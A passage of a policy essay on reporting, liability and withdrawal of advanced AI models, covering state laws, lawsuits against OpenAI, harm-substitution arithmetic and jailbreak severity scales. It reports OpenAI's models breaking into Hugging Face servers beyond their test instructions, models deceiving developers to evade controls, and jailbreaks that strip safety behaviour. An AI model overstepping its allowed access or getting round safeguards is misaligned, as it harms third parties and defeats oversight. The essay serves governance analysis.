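California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

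Most misuse described in providers' reports would not qualify. California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

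A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The bank fraud ring and the activist who broke into 14 organisations both fell far below that threshold. Even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July is a doubtful case. KQED reported that the models had been told to hack but not to enter another company's servers, and that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it to California only if the models' behaviour met the fourth description.

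Fifteen states then asked OpenAI directly for answers, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). A public demand can embarrass a company, but it doesn't legally oblige the company to report.

Neither state law lets an official switch off a model. New York's legislature first voted to prohibit the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that prohibition. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

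The federal government has mostly relied on promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 let companies voluntarily work with the government before releasing advanced models. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later. Mayer Brown describes another developer that showed the government its new models that month and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners, which the company called a short-term step. The arrangement was legally voluntary, but a company would find it hard to refuse such a request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

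On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Under the timetable reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

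Auditors could find weak monitoring before criminals do. But the Accord is not a statute, and it doesn't let the government withdraw a company's model if the company fails its audit. It might still have some legal effect through consumer law. If a company advertised that outside auditors checked its safeguards and then hired none, the FTC or a state could call that deceptive.

### Who pays for a user's crime?

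Courts can also put pressure on providers by making them pay for harm. Suppose a customer of the bank loses her savings to the fraud ring and sues the company whose model wrote the letter. She first has to show that she would not have lost the money without the model. The provider will answer that the ring could have used a different model or written the letter without one.

If she gets past that, she faces a second difficulty, because when a criminal deliberately causes harm, courts often treat the crime as breaking the link between the victim's loss and someone else's earlier carelessness. The main exception is a crime that the careless person should have foreseen. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may be liable for the next one.

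Providers publish long reports about misuse, so they can hardly say that it is unforeseeable. But a provider can foresee that somebody will commit fraud without being able to recognise a particular fraudster's letter, so a company that monitors carefully may miss the letter without having been careless. It would be unfortunate if these reports mainly served as evidence against the companies that publish them, because the most secretive provider would then be the safest from lawsuits.

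The Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold companies responsible for their customers' crimes. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State by failing to remove the group's accounts. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Docket Alarm's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexican Government's Gun Industry Suit* concludes that lawful sales are hard to connect with crimes other people commit later. But a special federal statute protected the gun makers, and AI companies have no such protection. The federal law that shields platforms from claims over their users' posts may not help AI companies much either, because the model writes the answer itself.

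In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. One of the state's examples is a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, who allegedly used ChatGPT. If the court considers that example in detail, it will have to decide how far a gunman's own choice relieves the company of responsibility. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also asks the court to make the defendants stop the practices it objects to and end the "dangerous public nuisance". Such an order could force OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works in Florida, which no federal agency has clear authority to require.

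California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of dangerous models was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

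The California case is a limited test of liability for misuse because OpenAI's own models, not a user, committed the break-in during OpenAI's own test. So the state doesn't have to explain why a company should be liable for a stranger's crime. Bonta said he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", and OpenAI would find it hard to blame anyone else. A victory for California would therefore do little to help the bank's customer on causation, but it could help her in another way if the court says what precautions a careful developer has to take.

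The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or clean air, and American courts disagree about whether selling a product can be one. Oklahoma's highest court ruled in 2021 that it could not, and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

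When those companies lost, the paint was still on the walls, so there was something to clean up. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. If the court believes this, it may see less reason to order changes to how the company now tests its models, although the state could still pursue the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

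## When is withdrawal better than a narrower fix?

Instead of withdrawing a model, an authority or provider could keep it available and block only the misuse, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5. The better choice depends on how much harm people do with the model, how much of that harm would move elsewhere, how much the fix would stop, and what lawful users would lose.

### The arithmetic of substitution

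Call the harm *H*, the share that would move to another model or tool *s*, and the share that the fix blocks *f*. A criminal blocked by the fix can go elsewhere just as easily as one who loses the whole model, so substitution reduces the benefit of both measures:

harm averted by withdrawal = *H* × (1 − *s*)

harm averted by the fix = *H* × *f* × (1 − *s*)

Here are the results for 100 units of harm and a fix that blocks 90% of it:

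| Substitution | Withdrawal averts | The fix averts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 9 |

The fix averts 90% as much harm as withdrawal in both cases. Substitution changes how much harm the remaining 10% represents, and withdrawal is better only if that amount exceeds the extra loss to lawful users. Suppose lawful users would lose 5 units from withdrawal and 1 unit from the fix, through false positives. Withdrawal is then better only if it averts over 4 units more harm than the fix. It does so at 10% substitution but not at 80%, and the two measures are equally good at 60%.

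Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*. It is probably very high for propaganda, since older models write well enough, and low for a hacking ability that only one model has. It also depends on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, consisting entirely of defences that competing developers already use. If the providers with the weakest safeguards adopted it, attackers would have fewer poorly protected models to switch to, and both withdrawals and fixes at other providers would prevent more harm.

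Withdrawing a model harms honest users less if they can switch to another, but most businesses take longer to switch than attackers do. A criminal can try another model the same evening, while a hospital has to test the replacement, check how it handles patient data and sign a contract. This delay is a reason to prefer a narrower fix.

It is easy to overestimate *f*. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but that technique accounts for only part of the harm people could do with Fable 5. If a technique accounts for a tenth of a model's misuse, blocking it completely gives an *f* of 10%. At 10% substitution, the fix would then avert 9 units and withdrawal would avert 90.

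A fix can also become less effective over time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that testers had found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences by January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours of trying. The next month, UK AISI published a stronger automated attack method. In June, AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks. These were different systems, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a provider should expect *f* to fall unless it keeps updating the fix.

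### Delay and harm that nobody can undo

A total of 100 units of harm could come from thousands of small frauds or one attack on a hospital. If a fix stops nine-tenths of misuse, the remaining tenth may do much more than a tenth of the harm, because the attackers who get past the fix are likely to be the most skilled.

A fix also takes time to build. If people do one unit of harm a day through a model and the fix takes 14 days, suspending the model until it is ready averts 12.6 units if 10% of the harm would shift to other tools, or 2.8 units if 80% would. The realistic choice is therefore often whether to pause the model while engineers work on it, rather than whether to remove it permanently.

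Someone usually has to make that choice before knowing how serious the problem is. Suppose officials think a bypass might let attackers do 1,000 units of harm over a weekend, but will more likely do none. A pause would cost lawful users 10 units. Without substitution, it is worthwhile if the chance of the bad outcome is above 1%:

10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

At 80% substitution, the pause could avert only 200 units, so the chance would have to be above 5%.

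Both thresholds are low, and irreversible harm is a reason to set them even lower. The best argument for acting quickly on thin evidence when the possible harm is great is that a provider can restore a withdrawn chatbot, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again.

This argument could apply to any capable model at any time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. To justify a pause, officials therefore need some evidence that a particular bypass is worse than the ones every other model has. A pause can also cause irreversible harm if an emergency service depends on the model.

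### A moral boundary

One proposal from AI ethics would base recalls on a boundary rather than a calculation. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as rain of up to 8 millimetres an hour. An AI system would have a morally defined area of operation, and leaving it would be grounds for a recall.

The proposal argues that inventing references was enough reason to take down Galactica, Meta's short-lived science model. Scientists expect one another to make claims that others can question and test. Nobody can check a reference that doesn't exist, so Galactica's invented references violated a basic rule of the field it was built for.

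This test lets people judge a system by what it does, which helps because it is hard to build fairness into a model but easier to notice when a running system treats people unfairly. Applying the test also means considering the viewpoint of everyone the system affects, including people who never chose to use it, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered.

But somebody has to draw the boundary. Scientists have largely agreed on theirs, but novelists, campaigners and police officers also use general chatbots, and they have no shared rules. The proposal accepts that principles differ between cultures and that a system might be recalled in one place but not another. A provider would be tempted to leave out any rule that is expensive to enforce, and a government might ban criticism of itself. A legislature can at least draw the boundary in public, as the EU did when it banned tools for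 making intimate images of people without their consent.

The test also ignores whether withdrawal is proportionate. ChatGPT invented references too, so the test, applied strictly, would have required withdrawing it within days of its launch, along with every competitor. Any model that someone has jailbroken has left its permitted area at least once. A boundary helps to identify what nobody should tolerate, but the remedy should also depend on how often the model crosses it and whether a narrower fix would stop that.

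### Scoring a jailbreak

The scale that Anthropic drafted with its Glasswing partners is meant to help judge whether a response is proportionate. It rates cyber jailbreaks from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

One hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to help with a single old flaw in a little-used program, and only after many skilled attempts. The researcher who found it has told only the provider. A second is a short text on a public forum that gets a model to give expert-level help with most kinds of attack. The top score for capability gain is 4, and the table is based on the assumption that the other axes have the same maximum.

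| Axis | What it measures | Minor case | Severe case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 2 | 15 |

The severe case would almost certainly be rated critical. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gave level 4 to a similar example, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The minor case would rank near the bottom. If it gave the attacker nothing new, scoring would stop at the first axis with a result of level 0.

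Capability gain compares the jailbroken model with the other tools an attacker could use, including weaker models, so it is closely related to substitution. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

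This is sensible for a decision about one model, but it means that whenever a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe on this scale, although nobody is any safer.

Adding the scores is also questionable. It would be right if one more point on any axis multiplied the risk by the same amount, because the scores would then behave like logarithms, but nobody has shown that this is the case. A widely known trick that works on everything but barely helps even a beginner could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, not far below the severe case. A secret technique that gives experts a new way into one important system might score only 5 or 6.

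Anthropic's draft partly deals with the second problem. Assessors may raise a level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with others. But they may not lower one, so the weak jailbreak keeps its high score.

Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but organisations misused its scores to decide what to repair first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US government eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. A later system, which predicts which flaws attackers will exploit within 30 days, can achieve the same coverage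 with an eighth of the repair work.

A jailbreak score has the same weakness. The same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can change a power company's systems than in one that answers questions about parcel deliveries. A provider that keeps logs could improve on the score by searching them for the technique, because a moderate jailbreak that criminals used yesterday may need a faster response than a severe one known only to its discoverer.

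The most obvious objection is that providers would be grading themselves. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a small, cheap model, so it would probably rank at level 0. That may well be correct, but Anthropic ran the tests and led the drafting of the scale after losing its newest product for nearly 19 days, so an official would reasonably want someone else to check.

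Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a later version of the idea in November. Its CVSS-style system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Involving more companies should stop each from inventing its own scale, but they would still be writing the rules for their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral host, such as the software security organisation OWASP. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI, and Resilient Cyber's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

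CNAS would give the assessment to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and judge it on four axes:

- how many kinds of request it works for
- whether it lasts beyond one exchange into long automated tasks
- how dangerous the unlocked material is
- how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

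Testing many models would give officials evidence about substitution that they apparently lacked, or ignored, in June. CNAS also lists responses of increasing severity: patching the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. It doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response. Anthropic left a similar gap when it promised to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" immediately for the worst jailbreaks but did not commit to taking a model offline at any score.

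### Who should decide?

There are good reasons to let companies make the first decision. A provider knows the most about its own model, can act within minutes, and can choose a small measure where an outside authority might only be able to order a large one. OpenAI showed that a company can be strict with itself when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though no customer depended on that model yet. X, by contrast, left Grok running while users made millions of sexualised images.

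Companies also need to hear about jailbreaks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that most AI companies exclude them from the programmes through which researchers report security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 pays nothing but is unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Reporting to other companies is particularly useful because a fix prevents more harm when other providers make it too. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks, not those for biological or chemical weapons.

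Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would let officials stop or discourage a model's release if outside assessors find the risks unacceptable. In the essay, published days before the June order and quoted by Rozenshtein, he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

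*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and prescribe safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. They would notice problems earlier than an official who learns of a jailbreak by phone. But hazard levels describe what a model can do, and a decision to withdraw it also depends on what rival models can do and who relies on it.

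Companies and the public need to know the standard for suspending a model, whoever makes the decision. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but did not publish it. It may be reasonable to keep some tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them. The level of risk at which the government would act is less sensitive, and without knowing it, a company can't tell what would get its model suspended.

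People who favour quick action, as Dilyn Loveless and Zvi Mowshowitz did over Fable 5, object mainly that outside assessment takes time. Their argument is strong for a pause of a few days but weakens the longer the pause lasts, because officials have had time to test the claim.

An emergency power could therefore expire automatically. For example, officials could suspend a model for 72 hours on limited evidence, but would then have to give their reasons to an independent panel or a judge, show how the model differs from others left online, and explain why a narrower fix wouldn't be enough. This would keep most of the benefit of acting quickly and make it harder for officials to use the power against a company they dislike.

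### Who loses money, and who loses a service

A provider that withdraws a model loses revenue immediately, while most of the harm from leaving it up falls on other people. O'Brien and colleagues add that withdrawal can damage the provider's reputation and create legal risks, and that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may lose ground to competitors that don't. The public, however, may blame officials for an attack they failed to prevent, but will hardly notice the work that customers couldn't do during a shutdown. Providers are therefore likely to withdraw models too rarely, and governments may do it too readily.

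If shared rules required every provider to pause a model above a certain level of risk, careful providers would lose fewer customers to competitors by doing so. Preparing for withdrawal would reduce what customers lose, which would make withdrawal easier to justify when it is needed.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company lets its customers send more requests per hour, which makes new automated agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services and energy suppliers. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss a fallback. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the attackers and improves its controls.

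Listing exempt customers in advance is important because nobody can sensibly decide at short notice which of a million customers would put lives at risk if they lost access. But the list can be too generous, since a thief could use any exempt customer's stolen credentials to reach the model. Exempt customers should therefore be monitored more closely, and their exemptions should cover only the tasks they can't interrupt.

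Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' records before operations. It could keep a second model ready, but one from the same provider might become unavailable at the same time, and one from another American company could face the same kind of order. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would avoid both problems, though the hospital would have to maintain and secure it. The cheapest fallback may be for doctors to read the records themselves, as long as enough of them still have the time and practice.

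The hospital has to test any fallback on real work before relying on it, because two models can give different answers to the same request, and a summary that leaves out a drug allergy is worse than no summary.

In a planned withdrawal, a month's notice lets customers adapt their software and compare replacements. In an emergency, it would also give attackers another month of use, so the notice should depend on the customer. A provider could cut off new and unidentified accounts at once, give established businesses a few days, and keep a restricted version running for critical services. Contracts should set out these terms in advance so that customers can plan for them.

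Rehearsing a withdrawal can reveal problems that a written plan misses. A provider could switch off a model for a small group of volunteers for an hour, check that requests go to the fallback, and find out which customers it can't reach. A company that uses models could block one on its own network for an afternoon and see what stops working, including tools that staff didn't know relied on the model. If Anthropic had rehearsed complying with an order that applied only to some users, it might have discovered before June that it couldn't check users' nationality.
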